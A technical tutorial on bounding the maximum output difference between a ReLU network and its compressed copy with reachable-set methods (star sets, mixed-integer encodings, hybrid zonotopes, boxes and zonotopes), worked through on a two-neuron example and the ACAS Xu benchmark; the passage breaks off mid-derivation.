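# Certifying how closely a compressed ReLU network matches its original by computing reachable sets

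## ReLU networks, compression and the largest output difference

Neural network compression replaces a trained network with a version that needs less memory, computing time or energy. Engineers compress networks to fit on phones, vehicles and aircraft, and they usually judge the result by its accuracy on a set of test inputs. That accuracy doesn't show how much the outputs of the two versions can differ on other inputs. For networks built from the ReLU, a piecewise linear function, reachable-set methods can bound this difference. They pass a whole region of inputs through the layers at once and return a set that contains every output the region can produce. Analyzing the original and compressed networks together then gives an upper bound on the difference between their outputs across the region.

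### The network and its compressed copy

A feedforward network computes its output in layers, without loops. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases (together, an affine map). It then applies the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, to every entry, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Starting from the input $x^{(0)} = x$, layer $i$ computes

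$$x^{(i)} = \max\left(0,\; W^{(i)} x^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}\right).$$

The last layer usually omits the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative. One entry of a layer, with its weights, bias and ReLU, is a neuron. A small network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output will serve as the running example:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2.1x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - 0.9x).$$

Its first layer has weights 2.1 and −0.9 and biases 0 and 0.5, and its output layer has weights 1 and −1.

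A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and its output is an affine function on each region. A neuron whose ReLU input keeps one sign on all the inputs of interest is linear there. A neuron whose ReLU input can be negative or positive is unstable. Unstable neurons make it hard to find the largest difference between two networks, which would otherwise take a few lines of arithmetic.

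Let $f$ be the original network and $g$ the compressed one. Pruning produces $g$ by deleting weights or whole neurons that contribute little, often with some retraining afterwards. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) formulates pruning as maximizing the pruned network's accuracy on a dataset, subject to a limit on the resources it uses. This objective does not limit how much $g$ can differ from $f$ on inputs outside the dataset.

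Quantization stores the weights, and often the values passed between layers, with fewer bits, rounding each number to a coarser grid. The connections between neurons don't change. Hardware that runs $g$ in integer arithmetic adds further rounding errors. An engineer can also train a smaller architecture to reproduce the outputs of $f$, which is called student-teacher training. The neurons of $g$ then need not correspond to neurons of $f$.

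The running example uses a crude form of quantization. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, round every weight to the nearest whole number, and they illustrate the difficulty of comparing networks with the functions 2.1x and 2x on inputs from −1 to 1. Rounding the weights of $f$ in this way, and leaving the bias of 0.5 alone, gives

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x).$$

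Practical quantization is much finer than rounding to whole numbers, but whole numbers let a reader check everything by hand. The second neuron makes the pair of networks slightly more complicated than 2.1x and 2x, because rounding changes the input at which that neuron switches off.

### Reachable sets and the output discrepancy

The input region $X$ is the set of inputs the guarantee covers. It is usually a box, meaning that each input coordinate has a lower and an upper limit. For the example pair, $X$ is the interval [−1, 1].

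Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, define the output reachable set of a network $f$ as $\{f(x) : x \in X\}$, the set of all outputs that $f$ produces on inputs from $X$. In the example, $f$ rises steadily from −1.4 at $x = -1$ to 2.1 at $x = 1$, so its output reachable set is the interval [−1.4, 2.1]. For $g$ it is [−1.5, 2].

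The exact set becomes complicated with more neurons and more outputs, so many methods compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and possibly some points that the network never outputs. The interval [−2, 3] is an over-approximation for $f$. A method is sound if it never leaves out a possible output, though it may raise a false alarm about an output that never occurs. It is complete if it eventually answers every question it is given. Many fast methods are sound but not complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats these two properties as the most important way to classify verification methods from a safety perspective.

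The quantity to bound is the output discrepancy,

$$d = \max_{x \in X} \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert .$$

For a single output, the norm is the absolute value. For several outputs, a common choice is the infinity norm, which is the largest absolute difference in any one output. Xiang and Shao (2022) call the same quantity "approximate bisimulation error" in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*.

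Both networks receive the same $x$ in this definition, but the intervals [−1.4, 2.1] and [−1.5, 2] do not show which outputs of $f$ and $g$ come from the same input. One can therefore infer little about $d$ from these two reachable sets alone.

The networks are epsilon-equivalent on $X$ if $d$ is at most a chosen number epsilon. Some papers require $d$ to be strictly smaller than epsilon, and for classifiers there is a separate property, agreement of the predicted class. A sound method computes an upper bound on $d$, which proves epsilon-equivalence if it is at most epsilon. A larger bound is inconclusive, because either the networks differ by more than epsilon or the bound is loose.

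### The exact answer for the example pair

The four hidden neurons of $f$ and $g$ switch on or off at only three inputs. Both first neurons switch at $x = 0$. The second neuron of $g$ switches off at $x = 0.5$, and the second neuron of $f$ at $x = 5/9$, roughly 0.556. Between these points everything is affine:

| Range of x | f(x) | g(x) | f(x) − g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.9x − 0.5 | x − 0.5 | −0.1x |
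| 0 to 0.5 | 3x − 0.5 | 3x − 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 5/9 | 3x − 0.5 | 2x | x − 0.5 |
| 5/9 to 1 | 2.1x | 2x | 0.1x |

The difference lies in [0, 0.1] and reaches 0.1 at both ends of the region, so the output discrepancy is exactly 0.1. A sound method must return a bound of at least 0.1 for this pair, and any excess over 0.1 is looseness in that bound.

Two details of the table are hard for approximate methods to handle. Between 0 and 0.5, rounding the first neuron adds 0.1x to the difference and rounding the second adds −0.1x, so the errors cancel. A method that bounds the two errors separately and adds the bounds loses this cancellation. Between 0.5 and 5/9, the second neuron is off in $g$ but still on in $f$, and the difference rises with slope 1, ten times as steep as on the outer pieces.

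### Why tests bound the discrepancy only from below

Testing any single input gives a lower bound on the discrepancy. The example networks differ by 0.07 at $x = 0.7$, so the discrepancy is at least 0.07, and further tests can only raise that bound. An upper bound must hold for all inputs in $X$, including the infinitely many that no test covers. A thousand tests on inputs between 0 and 0.5 would all measure a difference of exactly zero, even though the networks differ at $x = 0.7$.

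Samples can give an upper bound if we have already proved a limit on how steeply $f - g$ can change between them. For the example pair, the slope never exceeds 1, so a grid with spacing 0.01 determines the discrepancy to within 0.005. But proving the slope limit requires analyzing the whole region, and the grid becomes too large with more inputs, since 200 steps along each of five axes make 320 billion points.

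Test accuracy is weaker evidence than sampled differences because it does not measure the size of the output. If the sign of the output represents a yes-or-no decision, $f$ and $g$ make the same decision on every input in $X$, since both change sign only at $x = 1/6$. They therefore have the same accuracy on any test set. Multiplying the output weights of both networks by 1,000 leaves their accuracies unchanged but increases the discrepancy from 0.1 to 100.

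Accuracy is also an average, so newly correct answers can offset new errors. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that image classifiers with very different numbers of weights had comparable test accuracy but diverged considerably on a narrow subset of the images. Language models show the same pattern. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), accuracy stayed within 1% of the original model's for most quantization methods, tasks and models, but nearly all the quantization schemes changed a significant share of the individual answers.

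Measuring distance directly instead of accuracy helps only partly if the measure is still an average. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 language models. The usual distance measure for such models is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the next word fragment, averaged over a text. Felicio paired compression results from different models and texts whose rates of changed decisions differed by at least 10%. In 11% of these pairs, the copy that changed more decisions had the smaller KL divergence. These language models are far larger than any network in the reachable-set literature, and no certificate was available for them, so the studies are evidence only about averages.

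Li and colleagues argue that bounding the maximum difference over all inputs is too strict, because a single rare input can disqualify an otherwise good compressed network. They instead certify that the difference stays within epsilon on at least a given share of the region. In the example pair, the difference is at most 0.05 for $x$ between −0.5 and 0.55, which is 52.5% of $X$, but not on all of $X$. However, this kind of guarantee can hold even if the networks differ by more than epsilon on important inputs. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, the situations that call for a turn fill only a small part of the input space.

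### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's standard test case also comes from collision avoidance: ACAS Xu, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic is a lookup table that scores five advisories, which are clear of conflict and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a table with 120 million discrete states and 600 million scores. It takes more than 2 GB even after heavy thinning, and they estimated that older certified avionics would need a representation smaller than 120 MB. They trained a neural network to approximate the scores using about a thousandth of the storage.

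To speed up the computation, the developers then replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, which together need less than 3 MB. Each covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine intervals of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the five inputs to each network: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and about 13,000 weights and biases. Its five outputs are scores, one per advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

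The ACAS Xu networks are themselves compressed versions of lookup tables, and their average agreement with those tables can hide large differences between advisories. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the original tables. The networks matched the tables on 92% to 99% of the states where the correct advisory was "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of those where it was a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% agreement for turn advisories, but for their earlier single network, so the results are not directly comparable.

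Katz and colleagues point out that earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot prove that a continuous function has no faults. Their verifier produced an input on which one of the networks was inconsistent with the table. In work on certifying compression, an ACAS Xu network is instead the original $f$, and $g$ is a copy of it with shortened weights or fewer neurons.

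Small control networks like these dominate the literature for practical reasons. Their inputs are a few physical quantities, so a box can cover a meaningful part of the operating range, whereas a box around an image typically covers slight changes to one picture. Their mistakes can kill people, which is a reason to pay for a proof. The most important reason is their size, because exact methods may have to consider each unstable neuron in both of its states, and a pair of networks has twice as many neurons as one. When Katz and colleagues ran two copies of a network side by side to check a robustness property, they could finish the proof only on small networks.

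Habit also plays a part. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes ACAS Xu as the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, and it is still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 186 ACAS Xu problems with a time limit of 116 seconds each, alongside an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its benchmarks mostly concern the behaviour of a single network, so the classifier's size is little evidence of how large a pair of networks a verifier can compare. The competition's standard language for stating problems could not declare several networks until version 2.0, released in 2026.

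### Two lines of descent

Bounding the difference between two networks has roots in program verification and control engineering. Program verifiers have long used abstract interpretation, a framework for computing with sets that over-approximate the values a variable can take. Paulsen and colleagues present their interval analysis as an instance of this framework. Program verifiers have also long compared two versions of a program, and one technique for doing so joins both versions into a single "product program". Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) liken joining two neural networks to this technique in *Revisiting Differential Verification*.

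Control engineers compute the states that a vehicle or machine can reach from a set of starting states, and check that none of them is dangerous. When a neural network is the controller, this calculation needs the set of the network's possible outputs. Xiang and colleagues computed that set exactly for ReLU networks, one layer at a time, as a union of polyhedra.

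## Computing the exact output set layer by layer

The exact method of Xiang and colleagues represents the set of values each layer can produce as a list of polytopes whose union is exactly that set. A polytope is a bounded set described by finitely many linear inequalities, such as an interval, a convex polygon or a five-dimensional box. Papers in this field often write "polyhedron", which also covers unbounded sets.

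The affine part of a layer is easy to handle because multiplying by weights and adding biases keeps straight lines straight, so the image of a polytope is another polytope. In the running example, the first layer of $f$ sends $x$ to the neuron inputs $(2.1x,\; 0.5 - 0.9x)$, so the interval [−1, 1] becomes the line segment from (−2.1, 1.4) to (2.1, −0.4).

The ReLU then acts on each coordinate separately and bends only at zero, so it is linear on any part of the polytope where no coordinate changes sign. The planes on which some neuron's input is zero cut the polytope into such parts. The segment of $f$ meets the first neuron's plane at (0, 0.5), where $x = 0$, and the second neuron's plane at (7/6, 0), where $x = 5/9$. The ReLU flattens the part to the left of both cuts onto the vertical axis, leaves the middle part unchanged, and flattens the right part onto the horizontal axis. The result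 is a path of three segments joined end to end, which is a union of polytopes but not a single polytope.

### The theorem for one layer

Xiang and colleagues proved that this works for a layer with any number $n$ of neurons. Each input to the layer gives a pattern of $n$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for each active neuron, meaning one whose input is positive, and a 0 for each inactive one. If all neurons are active, the layer computes the affine map $Wx + b$. If all are inactive, the output is the zero vector. In the other $2^n - 2$ patterns, the layer keeps some coordinates of $Wx + b$ and sets the rest to zero.

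One formula covers all three cases. For a pattern $p$, let $P$ be the diagonal matrix with $p$ on its diagonal, so that multiplying by $P$ keeps the active coordinates and erases the rest. The inputs with this pattern, and the outputs they produce, are

$$X_p = \{x \in X : P(Wx + b) \ge 0,\; (I - P)(Wx + b) \le 0\}, \qquad Y_p = \{P(Wx + b) : x \in X_p\}.$$

The conditions on $x$ are linear inequalities, so $X_p$ is a polytope if $X$ is one, and $Y_p$ is an affine image of $X_p$. The layer's output set is the union of the sets $Y_p$ over all $2^n$ patterns. This union is exact because every input has a pattern and every point of $Y_p$ is the output of an actual input.

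The theorem's final formula for the mixed patterns mistakenly omits the factor $P$, although the derivation includes it. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) has the same error in its version for neural network controllers. Without the factor, the left part of the example's segment would keep its negative first coordinates, which a ReLU can't output.

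In a deeper network, the union of polytopes that one layer outputs is the input to the next. The same procedure applies to each polytope independently, so several processors can share the work. An output layer without a ReLU maps the polytopes without cutting them.

### Discarding patterns that no input produces

For most patterns $p$, the set $X_p$ is usually empty. In $f$, for example, both neurons are off only if $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 5/9$, which is impossible. A linear programming solver maximizes a linear function under linear inequalities, and it also reports when no point satisfies them. The method can therefore use one to check each $X_p$ and drop the empty ones.

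Xiang and colleagues tried the method on a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons. Its output set consisted of 1,250 polytopes, compared with the $2^{49}$ possible if every activation pattern produced one. The computation took 1,238 seconds, or 705 seconds in parallel on four processor cores. They also ran the network on 8,000 inputs and found every output inside the computed set. This tests only soundness, because an over-approximation would also have contained those outputs.

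This version of the method is practical only for small networks, because its algorithm loops over every mixed pattern of a layer for each polytope that enters the layer. A layer with seven neurons has 126 mixed patterns, but an ACAS Xu layer has 50 neurons and more than a quadrillion patterns, too many to list. Applying the ReLU one neuron at a time is better, because if the first few signs contradict each other, the algorithm can discard every pattern that begins with them at once.

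The other obstacle is how a computer stores a polytope. A list of inequalities makes cutting easy, because a cut adds one more inequality, but finding the inequalities of an affine image can take a lot of work. A list of corners makes mapping easy but cutting hard, and it can be enormous. A box in 50 dimensions has 100 faces but about $10^{15}$ corners. A method that alternates between maps and cuts keeps converting between the two lists. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) names these conversions and the computationally intensive affine maps as the main limits on the polyhedron method.

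### Star sets

A different description makes both operations cheap. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed star sets from the verification of large linear systems. A star has a centre $c$, basis vectors that form the columns of a matrix $V$, and linear constraints on the coefficients $\alpha$ of those vectors:

$$\Theta = \{c + V\alpha : C\alpha \le d\}.$$

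Every polytope is a star. For example, the input region [−1, 1] is a star with centre 0, the single basis vector 1 and the constraint $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$, so $\alpha$ equals $x$ here.

An affine layer turns the centre into $Wc + b$ and the basis vectors into $WV$, and leaves the constraints unchanged. For an ACAS Xu network, whose five inputs need five basis vectors, this is about as much work as running the layer on six ordinary inputs. Cutting the set to the points with $h \cdot x \le g$ also takes little computation, because it only adds one row to the constraints, $(h \cdot V)\alpha \le g - h \cdot c$.

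The algorithm goes through a layer as follows:

1. It maps the star with the layer's weights and biases.
2. It solves linear programs for the smallest and largest input of each neuron on the star. A neuron that stays positive needs no further work, and for one that stays negative the algorithm sets its coordinate to zero.
3. For each unstable neuron, it makes two copies of the star. One copy gets the constraint that the neuron's input is at least zero, and its points stay where they are. The other gets the opposite constraint, and the algorithm sets the neuron's entry to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.
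4. It passes all the resulting stars on to the next unstable neuron, and finally to the next layer.

The documentation of the group's software, VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, adds that linear programs can remove empty stars early. (It also describes step 3 as zeroing a column of $V$. By the definition above, the neuron's row becomes zero.)

In $f$, the first neuron's input ranges over [−2.1, 2.1] and the second's over [−0.4, 1.4], so both are unstable. Two rounds of splitting give four stars. One of them has the constraints $\alpha \le 0$ and $\alpha \ge 5/9$, and a linear program shows that it is empty. Three remain:

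| Constraint on α | Centre after the ReLU | Basis vector after the ReLU | Output | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.9) | 0.9α − 0.5 | [−1.4, −0.5] |
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 5/9 | (0, 0.5) | (2.1, −0.9) | 3α − 0.5 | [−0.5, 7/6] |
| 5/9 ≤ α ≤ 1 | (0, 0) | (2.1, 0) | 2.1α | [7/6, 2.1] |

The union of the three ranges is the exact output set of $f$, [−1.4, 2.1]. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to compute this set without stars when there is a single input, by splitting the interval wherever the slope changes and evaluating the function at the ends of each piece, where an affine function takes its extreme values. For $f$, this takes four evaluations, at −1, 0, 5/9 and 1. With more inputs, a linear program on each star finds the extremes.

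The rounded network $g$ has cuts at $x = 0$ and $x = 0.5$. Its three pieces have output ranges [−1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1] and [1, 2], so the full output range of $g$ is [−1.5, 2].

These two ranges imply that the output discrepancy is at least 0.1, because $f$ reaches 2.1 and $g$ never exceeds 2. The best upper bound from the ranges is 3.6, the distance from 2.1 to −1.5, which is 36 times the true value. More computation can't improve this bound, because the ranges are already exact and don't show which outputs come from the same input.

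Stars retain that information because no step of the algorithm renames or merges the coefficients. The $\alpha$ in an output star is still the $\alpha$ of the input region. Suppose we want every input for which $f(x)$ is at least 1.5. Only the third star contains outputs that large, and there $2.1\alpha \ge 1.5$ means $\alpha \ge 5/7$, so the inputs are all $x$ from 5/7 to 1.

Tran and colleagues used this to find every input that violates a requirement on an ACAS Xu network. The output set had 421 stars, 60 of which reached the forbidden region. Once the output set was known, computing the corresponding inputs took less than a second. A joint analysis of $f$ and $g$ relies on the same link between outputs and inputs.

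### How fast the exact method runs

The cleanest speed comparison is between the star method and the older polyhedron method, because Tran and colleagues ran both on 90 cores. On one ACAS Xu problem, the star method took 33 seconds and the polyhedron method took 1,520 seconds. On several others, the polyhedron method hit its one-hour limit. The star-set paper reports an average speed-up of more than 70 times.

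In the same experiments, stars were about 19 times faster than Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, but much of that speedup came from parallel computing, which Reluplex doesn't use. Tran and colleagues varied the number of cores on only one problem. On that problem, stars took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, while Reluplex took 653 seconds.

Tran and colleagues used the first release of the group's software, NNV (Neural Network Verification), to run the exact star method on all 45 ACAS Xu networks for two safety properties. On four cores, the method decided every case, taking 1,371 seconds in total for one property and 470 for the other. ReluVal, a verifier based on interval arithmetic, took 416 and 27 seconds. Checking whether a network satisfies a single property is therefore often faster without computing the exact set. Computing it is worthwhile for answering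 several questions about the same input region or finding all the violating inputs.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the MATLAB toolbox, NNV 3.0. It now handles convolutional, recurrent and graph networks, video classifiers, and control systems with a network in the loop. It can also let the weights vary within intervals, which is one way to model rounding. It doesn't yet support attention, the mechanism at the core of language models, or the fixed-point arithmetic of quantized hardware. The exact mode is one of several options, and the newer features mostly use over-approximations or sampling.

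Tumlin and colleagues also reran the exact mode on 20 ACAS Xu problems for each of the two properties, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem. It settled 11 problems for one property and 12 for the other, and ran out of time on the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 result, which averaged about 30 seconds per network for one property and 10 for the other on a machine with fewer cores. Perhaps the exact mode ran with less parallelism the second time. Neither set of timings should be taken as a fixed property of the method. For one of the properties, NNV's approximate mode proved more cases than the exact mode (ten against eight) because it finished within the limit.

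NNV's entry in the 2026 verification competition first searches for a counterexample, then usually tries increasingly tight over-approximations, and uses exact analysis last. Ladner and colleagues list it fifth among 13 tools. n2v, a Python successor from the same university, came eighth. It also computes exact star sets but doesn't need a MATLAB licence.

### Mixed-integer encodings

One can also leave the case distinctions to a solver. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, describe the whole network with linear constraints and one binary variable per neuron. For a neuron with input $z$ and output $y$, the constraints are

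$$y \ge z, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le z + M\delta, \qquad y \le M(1 - \delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $M$ is a large constant. If $\delta = 0$, the first and third constraints force $y = z$, so the neuron is active. If $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth force $y = 0$, and then the first requires $z \le 0$. Linear constraints with some whole-number variables form a mixed-integer linear program, for which mature commercial solvers exist.

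Lomuscio and Maganti prove that, if linear constraints describe both the input region and the output set, this program has a solution exactly when the network maps some input in the region to an output in the set. The program is directly connected to the polytopes above, because fixing all the binary variables selects one activation pattern of the whole network and leaves only linear constraints. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states as a theorem that the solutions of the exact constraints are the union of one polyhedron per pattern, and that the output is an affine function of the input on each polyhedron.

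Maximizing and then minimizing the output under these constraints gives the range of $f$. The maximum, 2.1, occurs at $x = 1$ with the first neuron on and the second off. The minimum, −1.4, occurs at $x = -1$ with the states reversed. A solver can find these values without trying every pattern. It can temporarily let a binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a quick bound, and discard every group of patterns whose bound is worse than the best solution so far.

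The constant $M$ must be at least the largest absolute value that any neuron's input can take, which is 2.1 for $f$. With $M = 1$, the constraints would exclude every input beyond ±0.476 without warning, and the solver would report a maximum of about 0.93, making an otherwise exact method unsound. A needlessly large $M$ is safe in theory, but it weakens the quick bounds and makes rounding errors matter more.

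Even with a good $M$, the solver makes rounding errors because it uses floating-point arithmetic. Lomuscio and Maganti therefore loosen the constraints that connect the layers by small amounts, and accept a solution if these amounts total no more than a tolerance, typically one millionth. So the method is exact in real arithmetic but has some slack in practice. They report that the encoding easily handles more than 500 ReLU neurons.

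With an encoding of this kind, each run of the solver finds only one maximum or minimum. This hardly matters for a network with one output, because two runs give its smallest and largest values. But an ACAS Xu network outputs five scores, so its output set can have a complicated shape, and each run shows only how far the set extends in one direction.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes are compact, like the mixed-integer encoding, but they are also sets that one can map, cut and reuse. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, each ranging over [−1, 1]. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations that the symbols must satisfy. A hybrid zonotope also restricts some of the symbols to the values −1 and 1. Fixing these binary symbols leaves a constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope with $k$ binary symbols is a union of $2^k$ constrained zonotopes, some possibly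 empty.

*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) starts by constructing the graph of a single ReLU, the bent line of points $(z, \max(0, z))$ for $z$ between $-a$ and $a$, from three parallelograms. The two lower edges of the first parallelogram form the bent line. A second parallelogram of the same shape touches the first only along the flat edge, and a third touches it only along the sloping edge. One binary symbol switches between the second and the third, and intersecting their union with the first leaves only the bent line. This takes four continuous symbols, one binary symbol and two equations.

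Connecting the neurons adds one equation per neuron, so a network with $N$ neurons needs $4N$ continuous symbols, $N$ binary symbols and $3N$ equations. For $f$, these numbers are eight, two and six. The two binary symbols allow four combinations, and the one with both neurons off is empty, as before. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) uses a slightly different construction with more continuous symbols and equations, but still only one binary symbol per neuron. Software such as the MATLAB toolbox *zonoLAB* (2023) can build these sets.

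The set that Ortiz and colleagues construct contains pairs of an input and its output, so it links the two as a star does. The same set works for any input region within the limits set by $a$. To analyze another region, one intersects the existing set with it, whereas the star algorithm would have to start again. This is convenient for a controller, whose reachable states change at every time step.

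The description of a hybrid zonotope grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while a list of stars can grow exponentially. Ortiz and colleagues present this as the main advantage over stars. It saves storage but postpones much of the work. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) points out that a hybrid zonotope is in effect a mixed-integer encoding of the network, which leaves the complexity to the solver. To find the number 2.1 from the eight continuous and two binary symbols for $f$, a solver still has to work out which neurons are on.

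## Enclosing the output set with boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds

Approximate methods propagate one simple shape through the network instead of a growing list of exact pieces. Where an unstable neuron would split the shape in two, they enlarge it to cover both parts. This avoids branching but over-approximates the output set.

The whole procedure is sound if the rule for each layer is sound, meaning that the shape it returns contains every output the layer can produce from values in the shape it receives. If the received shape contains every possible output of the previous layer, the returned shape contains every possible output of the current one, and the same reasoning applies through to the last layer. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026), who verify neural networks built as analog circuits, explain that if the final shape doesn't touch a set of unsafe outputs, the network can't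 produce any of them. If the two overlap, the network may still be safe, because the shape can also contain outputs the network never produces.

### Boxes

A box stores a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Suppose a neuron has weights $w_j$ and bias $b$, and its incoming values lie between $l_j$ and $u_j$. Its ReLU input then lies between

$$l = b + \sum_{w_j \ge 0} w_j l_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j u_j \quad\text{and}\quad u = b + \sum_{w_j \ge 0} w_j u_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j l_j .$$

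A negative weight swaps the lower and upper limits, because multiplying by a negative number reverses their order. ReLU is a nondecreasing function, so it maps $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$. Propagating the limits takes about two operations for every operation in an ordinary run of the network, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*.

In $f$, the ReLU inputs lie in [−2.1, 2.1] and [−0.4, 1.4], so the two neurons output values in [0, 2.1] and [0, 1.4]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [0 − 1.4, 2.1 − 0] = [−1.4, 2.1], which happens to be the exact output range.

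The box matches the true range of $f$ by coincidence. Interval subtraction pairs the largest value of one neuron with the smallest value of the other, even if no single input produces both. In $f$, the inputs $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ each produce one of these pairs. If the output layer added the two neurons instead, the box would be [0, 3.5], while the true range would be [0.5, 2.1].

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, call this the dependency problem. Their smallest example is $2x - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, where interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] instead of [0, 1]. Another is a toy steering network whose inputs are a distance between 4 and 6 and an angle between 1 and 5. Its true output range is [6, 16], but boxes give [0, 22]. Reaching 22 would require the distance to be 6 for one neuron and 4 for the other.

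Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, bound the excess width, which is how much wider the computed interval is than the true range. For a ReLU network, the excess is at most the width of the input box times the product of the norms of the weight matrices. This bound is loose for $f$, where it gives 8.4 although the actual excess is zero, but it guarantees that the excess shrinks to zero as the input box's width does.

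### Zonotopes

A zonotope avoids much of the dependency problem by expressing every neuron in terms of the same noise symbols. Let the vector $c$ be its centre and let the matrix $G$ hold the weights of the symbols, so that its points are $c + G\epsilon$ with every symbol in [−1, 1]. An affine layer maps it just as it maps a star, to

$$(Wc + b) + (WG)\,\epsilon .$$

This step is exact. A neuron's limits are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its weights. In $f$, the input is a single symbol, $x = \epsilon_1$, and the two ReLU inputs are $2.1\epsilon_1$ and $0.5 - 0.9\epsilon_1$. Both contain $\epsilon_1$, so the zonotope is still the exact line segment.

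The ReLU step is also exact for a stable neuron, as in the star method. For an unstable neuron, whose input $z$ has bounds $l < 0 < u$, the method encloses the ReLU graph between two parallel lines.

Picture the graph between $l$ and $u$. It runs flat from $(l, 0)$ to the origin and then climbs to $(u, u)$. The straight line joining its two ends has slope $\lambda = u/(u - l)$ and never falls below the graph. If we slide this line down until it supports the graph from below, it touches at the bend, which is the origin. The graph therefore lies between

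$$\lambda z \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda z - \lambda l .$$

The vertical distance between these lines is $-\lambda l = -ul/(u - l)$. Call half of this distance $\mu$. The line midway between the two is $\lambda z + \mu$, and the true output is never more than $\mu$ away from it. A new noise symbol accounts for this deviation:

$$y = \lambda z + \mu + \mu\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u - l)} .$$

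Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) give the step in this form in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*. The slope is chosen to minimize the strip's height. With any slope $s$ between 0 and 1, the strip must be at least $-sl$ high to include the left end of the graph and at least $(1 - s)u$ high to include the right end. Raising $s$ increases the first requirement and lowers the second, so the height is smallest where they are equal, at $s = u/(u - l)$.

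The first neuron of $f$ has $l = -2.1$ and $u = 2.1$, which gives $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.525$. The second has $l = -0.4$ and $u = 1.4$, which gives $\lambda \approx 0.778$ and $\mu \approx 0.156$. Their outputs are

$$y_1 = 0.525 + 1.05\epsilon_1 + 0.525\epsilon_2, \qquad y_2 \approx 0.544 - 0.7\epsilon_1 + 0.156\epsilon_3,$$

and the output of the network is

$$y_1 - y_2 \approx -0.019 + 1.75\epsilon_1 + 0.525\epsilon_2 - 0.156\epsilon_3 .$$

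The absolute values of the three weights add up to about 2.43, so the zonotope's output range is [−2.45, 2.41].

### Why the richer shape is looser here

The zonotope's range for $f$ is almost 40% wider than the box's because the strip around an unstable ReLU extends below zero, where no ReLU output can be, while a box cuts each neuron off at zero. At $x = -1$ the first neuron outputs 0, but the strip extends down to −1.05. At $x = 1$ the second neuron outputs 0, but the strip extends down to −0.31. These two errors account for the entire excess, since the first lowers the bottom of the range from −1.4 to −2.45 and the second raises the top from 2.1 to 2.41.

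In return, the zonotope can represent cancellation, but nothing cancels in $f$ because both of its terms increase with $x$. In the variant that adds the two neurons, $1.05\epsilon_1$ and $-0.7\epsilon_1$ partly cancel, and the zonotope gives [0.04, 2.1]. The box gives [0, 3.5], and the true range is [0.5, 2.1].

The zonotope also keeps the dependence on $x$, which the box loses at the first ReLU. Since $\epsilon_1$ is still $x$, the result for $f$ says that

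$$1.75x - 0.7 \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; 1.75x + 0.66$$

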